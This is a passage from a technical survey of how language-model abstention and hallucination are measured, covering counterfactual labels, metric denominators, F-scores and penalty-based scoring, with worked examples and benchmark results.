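The over-conservativeness score covers questions that the old version did get right:

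over-conservativeness = questions the new version declines ÷ questions the old version answered correctly

On a trivia test, prompting alone gave the 13-billion-parameter model a prudence score of 33.8% and an over-conservativeness score of 12.5%. The training method with the best balance between the two reached 67.7% and 15.9%. Most of the additional abstentions were therefore on questions that the model had not been able to answer before training. But the scores rest on the assumption that the trained model would have given the same answers as before if it had not abstained. That may not be true, because training can also change what a model gets right.

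Forced answers from the same model avoid that assumption, but the second prompt can change the answer. Pan and colleagues' prompts include ten example questions. In the most cautious first-pass version, six of the examples end in a refusal, whereas every example in the second pass has an answer. Zong and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much wording can matter. With forced answers included, GPT-5 mini answered about 48% of all the PopQA questions correctly with the simple prompt and 45% with the longer one. That three-point gap is small next to the differences in abstention, but it could matter when comparing two similar models.

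One remedy is to collect the model's answer before giving it the option to abstain, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does. The first answer therefore can't be a reluctant guess after a refusal. The model decides whether to answer or decline in a second run. The drawback is that every question needs both runs, whereas Pan and colleagues repeat only the questions that the model declined.

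The amount of reasoning should also be the same in both runs. On UtilityBench, a low level of reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on answerable questions from 61.3% to 75.5%. If a model reasons more when the evaluator forces it to answer than it did when it abstained, some sensible abstentions will look unwarranted because of the extra reasoning.

Errors in the reference answers can make an abstention look warranted when it wasn't. If the reference is wrong, or lists only one of several acceptable answers, the grader may reject a correct answer that the model gives when it isn't allowed to abstain. The evaluator then credits the model for abstaining, even though it would have answered correctly.

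### Lucky guesses

When a model abstains and is then forced to answer, a correct answer may still be a lucky guess. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic problems. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, although every problem had a definite answer. The researchers then removed the option and repeated the problems the models had answered "Unknown". About 66% of the new answers were right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

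If the model either knows an answer or picks at random among m options, the share it knows is:

known share = (forced accuracy − 1/m) ÷ (1 − 1/m)

For two options and an accuracy of 66%, the formula implies that the models knew the answer to 32% of the declined problems and guessed on the rest, getting half of those right. With four options, the same accuracy would imply that they knew 55%. The formula is crude, because models often have partial knowledge, but it shows how much raw accuracy can overstate what they knew.

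Ling and colleagues conclude that these abstentions reflect a bias rather than an inability to answer. Their best evidence is that the models abstained almost as often when the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean". But whether the abstentions were unwarranted depends on the penalty for errors. If a model has a 66% chance of being right, answering is clearly better when a mistake loses one point. When a mistake loses two points, the expected score from answering is 0.66 − 0.68 = −0.02, so abstaining is slightly better.

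Evaluators also can't use a model's stated reason for abstaining to decide which definition applies. Ling and colleagues asked models why they had abstained. For 94.6% to 100% of the abstentions, the stated reason was that the problem was impossible to answer, rather than a limit of the model, although all of those problems were answerable.

### Hindsight against foresight

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention earns nothing. If the model answers every question, its expected score is 40 − 60 = −20. If it abstains on all of them, it scores 0, so abstaining is the better choice on every question. Yet when the evaluator forces the model to answer, about 40 of the answers turn out right, and those 40 abstentions count as unwarranted under the counterfactual definition.

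These verdicts use information that nobody had when the model made its choice. A larger test doesn't solve the problem, because the share of unwarranted abstentions settles at 40% rather than shrinking to zero. More generally, for a model that knows its chances exactly and always makes the best choice:

expected share warranted by counterfactual = 1 − average chance of being right on the declined questions

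The share of abstentions on which the model would have answered wrongly is below 100% unless the model declines only questions it is certain to get wrong. This share falls as errors become more harmful, because the model should then require more confidence before answering. If an application requires 90% confidence, the model should decline questions it has an 80% chance of getting right, and four out of five of those abstentions will look like mistakes because the model would have answered correctly.

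The next table shows how a perfect decision-maker performs when every chance of being correct from 0% to 100% is equally common. The last column gives the summary score of Zong and colleagues, the share of would-be wrong answers that the model withholds minus the share of would-be correct answers it withholds. A score of 1 means the model withholds every wrong answer and no correct ones.

| Required chance | Questions declined | Declined questions it would have got right | Summary score |
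|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 70% | 35% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 90% | 45% | 0.18 |

The 70% row is relevant to Zong and colleagues' own experiment, in which the prompt told the model that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. Answering is worthwhile only if p − (1 − p) is more than 0.4, so p, the chance of being correct, must be above 70%. GPT-5 mini's summary score was 0.44 out of a maximum of 1, slightly above what perfect decisions would earn in the table. Its decisions were not necessarily close to perfect, because the real chances on PopQA are unlikely to be spread as evenly as those in the table, and the best possible score there is unknown. The 20% of its abstentions that were unwarranted in hindsight are only weak evidence of excessive caution, because when the model had to answer the questions it had declined, its stated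 confidence was most often near 30%, far below the 70% needed to make answering worthwhile.

Hindsight can still help compare abstention policies. If two models are equally likely to answer each question correctly and decline the same number of questions, the one that declines the questions it is least likely to get right will have more warranted abstentions on average. The comparison is misleading when one model abstains more because its prompt sets a higher penalty for errors, since correctly following that instruction lowers its share of warranted abstentions.

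Pan and colleagues define the Refusal Index as the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that a model declines and the probability that it would be wrong. Two passes show only one instance per question of whether the model declines and whether it is wrong, so they estimate the correlation from the totals, assuming that normally distributed hidden scores lie behind both outcomes. To check this estimate, they asked each question 100 times and measured how well a model's frequency of answering separated right answers from wrong ones. The index had a correlation of 85% with this measure. It is therefore a reasonable measure of a model's overall judgement, but it can't show whether a particular abstention was warranted.

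### Estimating the chance of being right

To apply the expected-value definition, an evaluator needs the chance that the model will answer each question correctly. The simplest way to estimate it is to ask the question many times, with some randomness in the output, and count the correct answers. Yang and colleagues took ten answers per question to label their training data. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes running GPT-4o 20 times to measure difficulty.

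With small samples, an evaluator will often put a question on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, and the threshold for answering is 50%. If the evaluator samples ten answers, five or more will be right 37% of the time, and the evaluator will then wrongly label an abstention as unwarranted. This error rate falls to 24% with 20 answers and about 3% with 100. Questions further from the threshold need fewer samples, so an evaluator can start with ten and add more only for the close cases.

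The cut-off for counting a question as known matters as much as the sample size. Yang and colleagues counted a question as known if at least one of ten sampled answers was correct. By that rule, a question the model has only a 5% chance of answering correctly would count as known 40% of the time. They acknowledge that judging knowledge from correct answers is far from perfect. Their cut-off suits a model that should attempt anything it might know. But a model that should answer only when it has at least a 50% chance of being correct should decline most questions where about one sampled answer in ten is correct.

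Abstentions vary between runs. Ling and colleagues gave the models three more attempts at each problem they had declined, with "Unknown" still available. The models abstained all three times on 66.1% of the problems and answered the rest at least once. A single run can therefore misrepresent both what the model knows and how often it declines.

Repeated sampling also has a flaw that more samples won't fix, because it measures how consistent the answers are, and a model can be consistently wrong. If a model learned a false date in training, it may repeat that date in all 100 runs. Its estimated chance of answering correctly is then 0%, which makes any abstention warranted, even though the model may have had no information that distinguished this question from others it gets right. The alternative is to group questions for which the model has similar confidence. If 40% of the answers in a group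 are right, then 40% is a fair estimate for each question in it, given the information available to the model. This method needs fewer runs, but it hides differences within each group and depends on an informative confidence score.

A model's actual chance of being correct can also differ from its own estimate. If the required chance is 50% and a model estimates 30% on questions it would get right 70% of the time, its abstentions are consistent with its estimate but unwarranted by its actual chance. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that scoring rules can give a model a reason to abstain at the right level without ensuring that its estimate is accurate. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) lists three conditions for following a stated threshold. Abstention must be an available reply, the threshold must apply to a probability of being correct, and the model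 must have a usable estimate of that probability and use it. An unwarranted abstention may therefore come from a poor estimate or from a failure to act on a good one, and the evaluator has to record the model's confidence to tell which.

### Which definition suits which test

By-question labels are best for testing whether a model detects a false premise or missing information. Such a test should give no credit for a lucky guess, such as the right drug dose for a dog whose weight the user didn't give. The labels are also easy to reuse because they seldom depend on the model. But they are useless for judging abstentions on tests like SimpleQA, where they would count every abstention as a mistake.

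Counterfactual labels from forced answers directly estimate how many correct answers an abstention policy withholds and how many errors it prevents. A developer can use these estimates to compare two prompts, but should report them as correct answers lost and errors avoided, not as good and bad decisions.

To judge the decisions themselves, the expected-value definition is the right one, provided that the evaluator can estimate the chances and justify the cost of an error. That cost need not be the same for every question. UtilityBench assigns each question its own cost L for a wrong answer, and the main setting charges 2 points for refusing an answerable question. Lei and colleagues show that answering is then the better choice if the chance of being right is at least:

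(L − 2) ÷ (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L = 8 points and a refusal loses 2, a model should answer only when its chance of being correct is above 67%. A model with a 50% chance can expect 0.5 − 4 = −3.5 points from answering, so it does better to refuse. The benchmark still classes that refusal as inappropriate because the question has an answer. Tests that mix answerable and unanswerable questions can avoid this conflict by using each question's label to judge abstentions on the unanswerable ones and expected value to judge the rest.

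An evaluator who has only one forced answer per question can still apply the expected-value definition to groups of questions. Suppose the required chance of being right is 50% and a model declines 200 questions with similar confidence. If 140 of the forced answers are right, the model was too cautious on these questions as a group. If only 80 are right, abstaining was the better policy, even though those 80 abstentions would count as mistakes in hindsight.

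## Computing rates from the counts

Every rate in this field is one count divided by another. Papers differ mainly in the denominator they use, and they often give different fractions the same name.

Suppose a model takes a 100-question test. It gets 50 right, gets 20 wrong, and declines 30. The evaluator then makes it answer the 30 it declined, and it gets 6 right and 24 wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
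|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Declined, then forced to answer | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The main rates all come from these counts.

| Rate | Calculation | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 70/100 | 70% | How often does the model answer? |
| Accuracy | 50/100 | 50% | How often does the user get a correct answer? |
| Overall wrong rate | 20/100 | 20% | How often does the user get a wrong answer? |
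| Selective risk | 20/70 | 28.6% | If the model answers, how likely is the answer to be wrong? |
| Hallucination rate | 20/50 | 40% | When the model fails to give a correct answer, how often does it give a wrong one? |
| Abstention precision | 24/30 | 80% | If the model declines, how likely is it that its answer would have been wrong? |
| Abstention recall | 24/44 | 54.5% | What share of the questions it would get wrong does the model decline? |
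| Over-conservativeness | 6/56 | 10.7% | What share of the questions it would get right does the model decline? |

The first five rates can be computed from the grades alone. The last three also depend on which abstentions were warranted, which is judged here from forced answers. Precision and recall have to be read together, because most of this model's abstentions prevented an error, but it still answered 20 of the 44 questions it would get wrong.

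### Three denominators for the hallucination rate

The example model gives 20 wrong answers, and its "hallucination rate" can be 20%, 28.6% or 40%, depending on the denominator. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) divides by all questions, which gives 20%. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) divides by answered questions, which gives 28.6%. Artificial Analysis and *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for healthcare assistants, divide by all responses that are not correct, which gives 40%.

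The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking of models. Bang and colleagues tested models on short questions written from Wikipedia pages. The last three columns below show the rates computed from their published results with each denominator.

| Model | Declined | Wrong ÷ all questions | Wrong ÷ answered | Wrong ÷ not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 8.2% | 48.4% | 9.0% |
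| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 11.6% | 26.8% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 43.3% | 45.2% | 91.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest hallucination rate of the three models under two definitions and the highest under the third. It declined most questions, so it gave few wrong answers in total, but nearly half of the answers it did give were wrong.

The Artificial Analysis version is the easiest to misread, because its denominator shrinks as a model learns more. Suppose the example model learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline. It now gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and declines 10. It gives no more wrong answers than before, and its selective risk falls from 28.6% to 22.2%, but its hallucination rate rises from 40% to 66.7% (20/30). The rate describes what a model does when it lacks the right answer, so it can't show how often a user will meet a false one. Anyone who also has the accuracy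 can convert it:

overall wrong rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lowest. By this formula, it was wrong on about 22% of the questions, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Partial answers complicate the figure further. The exact formula, which Artificial Analysis still uses, is:

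hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

If the grader marks 4 of the example model's 20 wrong answers as partial, the rate falls from 40% to 32% (16/50). The launch announcement by Jackson and colleagues described the denominator as only incorrect answers and abstentions, which would give 34.8% (16/46). A lenient grader therefore lowers the hallucination rate even if the model never abstains.

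A fourth usage changes the numerator as well. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a hallucination whenever a model answers a question it should have declined. In one test, the researchers gave models 100 questions without supporting evidence and marked every answer as a hallucination, even if the model had correctly recalled a fact from its training.

Selective risk suits a user deciding whether to trust an answer, but the overall wrong rate matters more to an operator who has to deal with the consequences of errors. Readers can calculate either if a paper publishes the counts.

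### Abstain accuracy, abstain F1 and their variants

Several papers combine good answers and good abstentions in one number. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, sort responses into the same four groups as the first table above and define two such scores. Abstain accuracy is the share of all questions on which the model made the right choice in hindsight:

abstain accuracy = (answered correctly + declined and would have been wrong) ÷ all questions

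The example model scores 74% (50 + 24 out of 100). Abstain F1 is the harmonic mean of abstention precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

abstain F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This is 64.9% in the example. Feng and colleagues also report "reliable accuracy", which is 100% minus selective risk, and "effective reliability", which is the net score.

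Abstain accuracy depends partly on how well a model does on the underlying questions, although it has been described as independent of this. A model that never abstains has an abstain accuracy equal to its ordinary accuracy, so it would score 90% on an easy test where it gets 90% of the questions right. Feng and colleagues found that ChatGPT had a higher average abstain accuracy (61.6%) than Mistral-7B (52.4%) and suggested that better models may also be better at abstaining. Some of that gap could come from ChatGPT answering more questions correctly.

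Abstention recall also has two versions when the labels belong to the questions. Suppose the totals are the same, but 30 of the 100 questions have no valid answer. The model declines 24 of these and answers the other 6. It also declines 6 answerable questions and gets 14 answerable ones wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues divide the correct abstentions by the number of questions that call for abstention, so recall is 80% (24/30). A survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), *Know Your Limits*, adds the 14 wrong answers to answerable questions to the denominator, on the view that the model should have declined those too, which lowers recall to 54.5% (24/44). *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* uses the survey's definition and points out that its recall therefore differs from the narrower version.

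The name of a metric is often a poor guide to its formula. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "abstention rate" for the narrower recall, while Wen and colleagues use it for the share of all questions declined. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), abstentions are the negative class, so "precision" describes the model's answers. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) treats correct answers as the positive class and calls the resulting F1 score "Hallucination F1", although a higher value is better. The example model scores 79.4% on it:

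Hallucination F1 = 2 × 50 ÷ (2 × 50 + 20 + 6)

Researchers also disagree about which of these scores should be the main one. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was generally high on AbstentionBench, so they focused on recall. *TIAR* (2026), which trains models to abstain and tests them on the same benchmark, uses abstention F1 as its main score.

### Why precision and recall don't transfer between datasets

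Abstention precision depends heavily on the base rate, here the share of questions the model would get wrong if it answered all of them. The base rate in the example is 44%. The table below changes only the base rate. In every row, the model declines 54.5% of the questions it would get wrong and 10.7% of those it would get right. The last column gives the F1 score of a model that declines everything.

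| Base rate | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 from declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.1% | 54.5% | 43.5% | 18.2% |
| 44% | 80.0% | 54.5% | 64.9% | 61.1% |
| 80% | 95.3% | 54.5% | 69.4% | 88.9% |

Precision rises from 36% to 95% although the model doesn't improve, because on a hard test almost any abstention prevents an error. On the hardest test, the model would get a better F1 score by never answering. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves the general result that a classifier that can't tell cases apart gets its best expected F1 by assigning all of them to the positive class, whatever the base rate. When abstention is the positive class, this means declining every question.

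Recall stayed constant in the table only because the calculation held it fixed. When a model decides whether to answer based on its confidence, its recall can change with the mix of questions even if its rule stays the same. Suppose a test has two kinds of questions, which the model has an 80% and a 20% chance of getting right, and the model answers the first kind and declines the second. With 80 questions of the first kind and 20 of the second, it would get 32 wrong if it answered everything, and it declines 16 of those, so its recall is 50%. With 20 of the first kind and 80 of the second, it would get 68 wrong and declines 64 of those, so its recall is 94%. Its precision is 80% on both tests.

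Published results show effects of this size. Şenol prompted eleven models to assess what they knew before answering, and had them abstain if their confidence was too low. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models declined about 100 of 817 questions on average. The precision was 31.3%, meaning that 31.3% of those abstentions were on questions the same models had got wrong when forced to answer. This is more than twice the precision of abstaining at random, which would have been 13.1% because the models got 13.1% of all the questions wrong when forced to answer. On a second set of questions, the five models tested got 41.2% wrong when forced to answer, so random abstention there would have had a higher precision than the real method had on TruthfulQA.

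Abstain F1 can be just as misleading. Feng and colleagues tested a method that samples several answers and abstains if too few agree. With Mistral-7B, it had an F1 of 0.551 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 0.880 on Knowledge Crosswords, a much harder test in which each question combines several facts. Yet 79% of the answers it gave on Knowledge Crosswords were wrong, compared with about 40% on MMLU. The published figures imply a base rate of about 88% on the harder test, so declining every question would have given an F1 of about 0.94. A training method in the same study did decline every question on that test, but Feng and colleagues treated this as a failure and gave it no score.

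Dividing precision by the base rate helps a little. Şenol's method is then 2.4 times the random level on TruthfulQA, and the example model is 1.8 times. But even these ratios are not comparable, because the highest possible ratio is 100% divided by the base rate, which is 7.6 for Şenol's method and 2.3 for the example model.

Using the same questions for every model doesn't fully solve the problem when the labels come from forced answers, because a stronger model gets fewer of them wrong and so has a lower base rate. Precision and recall are safest for comparing ways of abstaining that share the same questions and underlying answers. *Do I Really Know?* similarly treats unnecessary abstentions as a fair measure only between methods built on the same model.

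### The SimpleQA F-score and the guessing it rewards

SimpleQA has its own single score. Wei and colleagues take the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on answered questions. If C is accuracy and A is coverage, accuracy on answered questions is C/A, and the score simplifies to:

F = 2 × C × (C/A) ÷ (C + C/A) = 2C ÷ (1 + A)

The example model has C = 0.5 and A = 0.7, so its F-score is 1/1.7, or 58.8%. The F-score measures something different from abstain F1 (64.9%) and Hallucination F1 (79.4%), and it is easy to calculate because it requires no forced answers.

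The F-score does penalise wrong answers, but only lightly. Suppose the example model considers answering one more question, with a probability p of being right. Its expected number of correct answers rises from 50 to 50 + p, and its number of answers rises from 70 to 71. The expected F-score improves if:

2 × (50 + p) ÷ (100 + 71) > 2 × 50 ÷ (100 + 70)

This holds whenever p is above 50/170, or 29.4%, which is half of the model's F-score. In general, answering raises the expected F-score when p is greater than C ÷ (1 + A), which equals F/2. Lipton and colleagues proved the corresponding rule for ordinary F1 in classification, where the best threshold is half of the best achievable F1 if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Since F can't exceed 100%, the threshold for answering is never above 50%.

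Wei and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They warn that a model gains from guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure, a point they credit to Adam Kalai. But 50% is the upper limit, and the threshold is usually much lower. In their results, o1-preview had the highest F-score, 44.8%, so it would have gained from any guess with more than a 22.4% chance of being right. The weakest models have the most to gain from guessing because their thresholds are lowest. For Claude 3 Haiku, with an F-score of 8.2%, the threshold was 4.1%.

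In the same results, GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38.4% against 35.0%), despite getting more questions wrong. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. Per 100 questions, GPT-4o answered 34 more, with about 9 more correct answers and 25 more wrong ones. It ranks higher because this 27% success rate on the additional answers exceeds the 17.5% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have needed to raise its own score.

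F1 has remained in use despite this. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removed duplicates and wrong labels from the benchmark, among other changes, and cut it to 1,000 questions, but kept F1 as the headline result. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1, 55.6%, which implies a threshold of about 28%.

The threshold also depends on the rest of the test. A model that is 25% sure of an answer should answer if its F-score is 40% and abstain if its F-score is 60%, even though a mistake would harm the user equally in both cases. Wei and colleagues suggest instead deducting a fixed number of points for each wrong answer, which makes the required confidence the same for every model and every question.

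## Choosing a penalty for wrong answers

The usual rule for penalising errors gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and takes away L points for a wrong answer:

score = (correct answers − L × wrong answers) ÷ all questions

If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p − L(1 − p). Abstaining earns 0, so answering is the better choice when:

p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L ÷ (1 + L)

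The right-hand side is the threshold t. The table below gives t for four penalties, along with the expected score for an answer that has a 70% or 85% chance of being right.

| L | Threshold t | Expected score at 70% | Expected score at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 | +0.40 |
| 4 | 80% | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 | −0.50 |

An evaluator can also choose the confidence threshold t that an application needs and set the penalty to L = t ÷ (1 − t). OpenAI's 2025 preprint gives this formula, although one of its examples incorrectly lists the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 instead of 3.

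The score also depends on coverage and selective risk in a simple way:

score = coverage × [1 − (1 + L) × selective risk]

A model therefore needs a selective risk below 1 ÷ (1 + L) to score above zero, which is the score for declining every question. When Wei and colleagues suggested this kind of scoring for SimpleQA, they noted that at L = 9 a model would have to get more than 90% of its answers right, and the best of the eight models they tested got 47% right.

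### Other ways to write the same rule

Some evaluators give credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p, so answering is better than abstaining when p is above t. Another version deducts t for every answer, right or wrong, so a correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t and an abstention scores 0. The expected score from answering is then p − t, so the threshold is again t.

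The next table scores the example model from the previous section, which got 50 of 100 questions right, got 20 wrong and declined 30. The penalty is 4, so t is 0.8.

| Form | Correct | Abstention | Wrong | Example model | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −4 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Charge for each answer | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

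Dividing the first row by 1 + L, which is 5 here, gives the second row, and adding 0.8 to the second gives the third. These changes are the same for every model, so they can't alter a ranking at a given penalty, but they do change how good a score looks. The example model's 0.74 in the third row looks respectable, even though it is below the 0.80 a model would get for never answering.

The form does matter when an evaluator averages scores over several thresholds. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* subtracts t for each answer and averages the scores at thresholds of 65% and 85%. The penalty form would multiply the score at 65% by about 2.9 and the score at 85% by about 6.7, which would more than double the weight of the 85% threshold relative to the 65% threshold.

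That study also shows why the score for declining everything is a useful baseline. The researchers compared two ways of deciding which of a model's answers to release: a filter based on the model's confidence and a separately trained selector. The selector scored higher than the filter on both sets of questions, but on NQ-Open it still scored lower than releasing nothing.

### How the penalty decides the ranking

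Suppose two new models, again called A and B, take a 100-question test. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and model B gets 45 right and 5 wrong.

| L | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 42 |
| 1 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | −60 | 25 |
| 9 | −210 | 0 |

Model A has 15 more correct answers and 25 more wrong ones, so the two tie when 25 errors cost as much as 15 correct answers earn, at L = 15/25 = 0.6. In general, if A has more correct answers and more wrong answers than B, the crossover is:

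L* = (A's correct − B's correct) ÷ (A's wrong − B's wrong)

Model A scores higher when the penalty is below L*, and model B scores higher when it is above L*. If one model has more correct answers than the other and no more wrong ones, it scores higher at every penalty, so there is no crossover.

The crossover corresponds to a threshold of 0.6/1.6 = 37.5%, which is also the success rate on A's 40 additional answers, 15 of which were right. Those answers are useful only in an application that would accept answers with a 37.5% chance of being right.

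A single penalty can therefore hide a choice that the reader should make. An evaluator who knows the application can justify one value. If a correct answer saves a worker one hour and a wrong one wastes four hours, L is 4. But a public benchmark has no single user whose gains and losses could set the value. OpenAI's preprint similarly argues that penalties based on real harms would be ideal but are impractical because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users.

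Benchmarks should therefore report scores at several penalties, such as 0, 1, 4 and 9, and publish the counts so that readers can try others. If the ranking of two models changes with the penalty, the report should also give the penalty at which their scores are equal. These scores show how well a model's existing behaviour suits each penalty, but not how the model would behave if the prompt stated the penalty.

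### The net score and the Omniscience Index

The net score is the rule with L = 1. It is easy to explain, but on a hard test it can favour models that rarely answer. All eight models in the original SimpleQA results have negative net scores. GPT-4o has the second-highest F-score but only the sixth-highest net score, at −22.6%. Claude 3 Haiku, which has the lowest F-score, has a higher net score than GPT-4o, at −14.5%, because it declined most of the questions.

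Artificial Analysis uses the net score as the main result of AA-Omniscience, under the name Omniscience Index. Jackson and colleagues define it as:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + partial + incorrect + not attempted)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A partial answer counts the same as an abstention, so answering "25" when the reference is 24.8 neither gains nor loses points. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was more accurate, at 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% means it got about 49% of the questions wrong, which gives an index of about −10.

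Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider the case rare, since the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. Declining every question is indeed rare, but any model with a negative index could raise it by declining a random share of the questions it now answers, without getting any better at telling which answers are wrong.

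### Effective reliability for questions about images

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version called effective reliability for systems that answer questions about images. These systems can help people with visual impairments, who often can't check an answer themselves. Effective reliability subtracts a penalty c for each wrong answer, where c has the same role as L.

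Each question in the test has answers from ten people, and an answer's score depends on how many of them gave it. An answer that four or more people gave earns 1 point, while one that a single person gave earns about 0.3. The penalty applies only to answers that none of the ten gave, which is a lenient definition of a wrong answer.

Whitehead and colleagues tested four models with penalties of 1, 10 and 100 for a wrong answer. They trained a selector to predict whether each answer was right, and chose its threshold for each penalty using questions that were not in the test set. The table shows the results, in per cent, for CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four models.

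| Cost | Score when answering everything | Score with selector | Coverage with selector | Selective risk with selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7 | 55.5 | 79.1 | 18.2 |
| 10 | −153.3 | 25.9 | 39.6 | 5.4 |
| 100 | −2,162.8 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 0.6 |

As the penalty rises, the best threshold becomes stricter, and the system answers fewer questions and makes fewer errors. A perfect selector would withhold only the wrong answers and score 70.0, the model's accuracy, at every penalty. The gap between 8.0 and 70.0 therefore measures how poorly the selector separates right answers from wrong ones when the penalty is very high.

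High penalties also magnify mistakes in the reference answers, so a very high penalty is useful only if the references are almost free of errors. Whitehead and colleagues hand-checked the answers marked wrong at a penalty of 100. Most were wrong, and correcting the rest changed the scores slightly but not the rankings. The problem could be worse on other tests. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA questions have faulty references or are ambiguous. If graders marked a perfect model wrong on all of those, it would score (97 − 3L)%, which is 70% at L = 9 and −203% at L = 100.

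*Lost in Contrast* (2026) used the measure to test two new ways of generating answers on nine models. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, both new methods beat an existing one for every model at all three penalties. But at penalties of 10 and 100, every fixed policy the paper compared on VizWiz and on a set of food photographs scored below zero. So a method can apparently beat others and still leave the system worse than one that never answers.

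### A test of retrieval systems at L = 4

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) applied a penalty of 4 to wrong answers from commercial systems that search a collection of documents before answering. They tested products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, along with a model that had no documents. Each system answered the 1,000 SimpleQA Verified questions three times, and a panel of three language models graded the answers by majority vote.

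The researchers gave each product the same 1,000 documents, one for each question. They later found that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer, and kept the 18 matching questions as "canaries" to see whether a system would answer without support. Any answer to a canary counted as wrong, even if it was factually correct.

| System | Accuracy | Abstained | Right when answering | Canaries answered | Score at L = 4 |
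|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Google Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
| No documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | Exempt | −1.933 |

The three products were almost equally reliable when they answered and differed mainly in how often they declined. Gemini had the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's product had the highest score at each of the four penalties tested (1, 2, 4 and 9).

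Part of that result comes from the canary rule, because 33 of Gemini's answers to canaries were factually correct, compared with 6 for each of the other products. The last three columns below show the scores when those answers are counted as correct.

| System | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 9 | L = 1, no canary rule | L = 4, no canary rule | L = 9, no canary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 | 0.929 | 0.872 | 0.777 |
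| Google Gemini | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 | 0.938 | 0.848 | 0.698 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 | 0.844 | 0.777 | 0.665 |

Without the rule, Gemini leads at L = 1 and stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai even at L = 9. The rule makes sense for a company that wants answers only from its own documents, but it measures whether answers stick to those documents rather than whether they are factually wrong. A report that uses such a rule should give the scores with and without it.

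The ranking at L = 4 is also less certain than it looks. OpenAI's lead over CustomGPT.ai was statistically significant, but its lead over Gemini narrowly missed the corrected threshold, and the gap between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai could easily be chance. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product benefits from the canary rule because it answered the fewest canaries. They disclose this and have released their logs, and their product still came last of the three at L = 4. They also found that the other two products had received an instruction to decline unsupported questions but theirs had not, so the abstention rates were measured under different conditions.

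### Negative marking in human exams

Examiners have long used the same idea to discourage guessing. OpenAI's preprint lists several national exams that deduct or once deducted points for errors, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. The usual deduction on a question with n options is 1 ÷ (n − 1). With five options, a blind guess then has an expected score of:

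1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0

Without the deduction, a blind guess would score 0.2 on average. The deduction removes that gain, but a student who can rule out even one option still gains on average by guessing among the rest.

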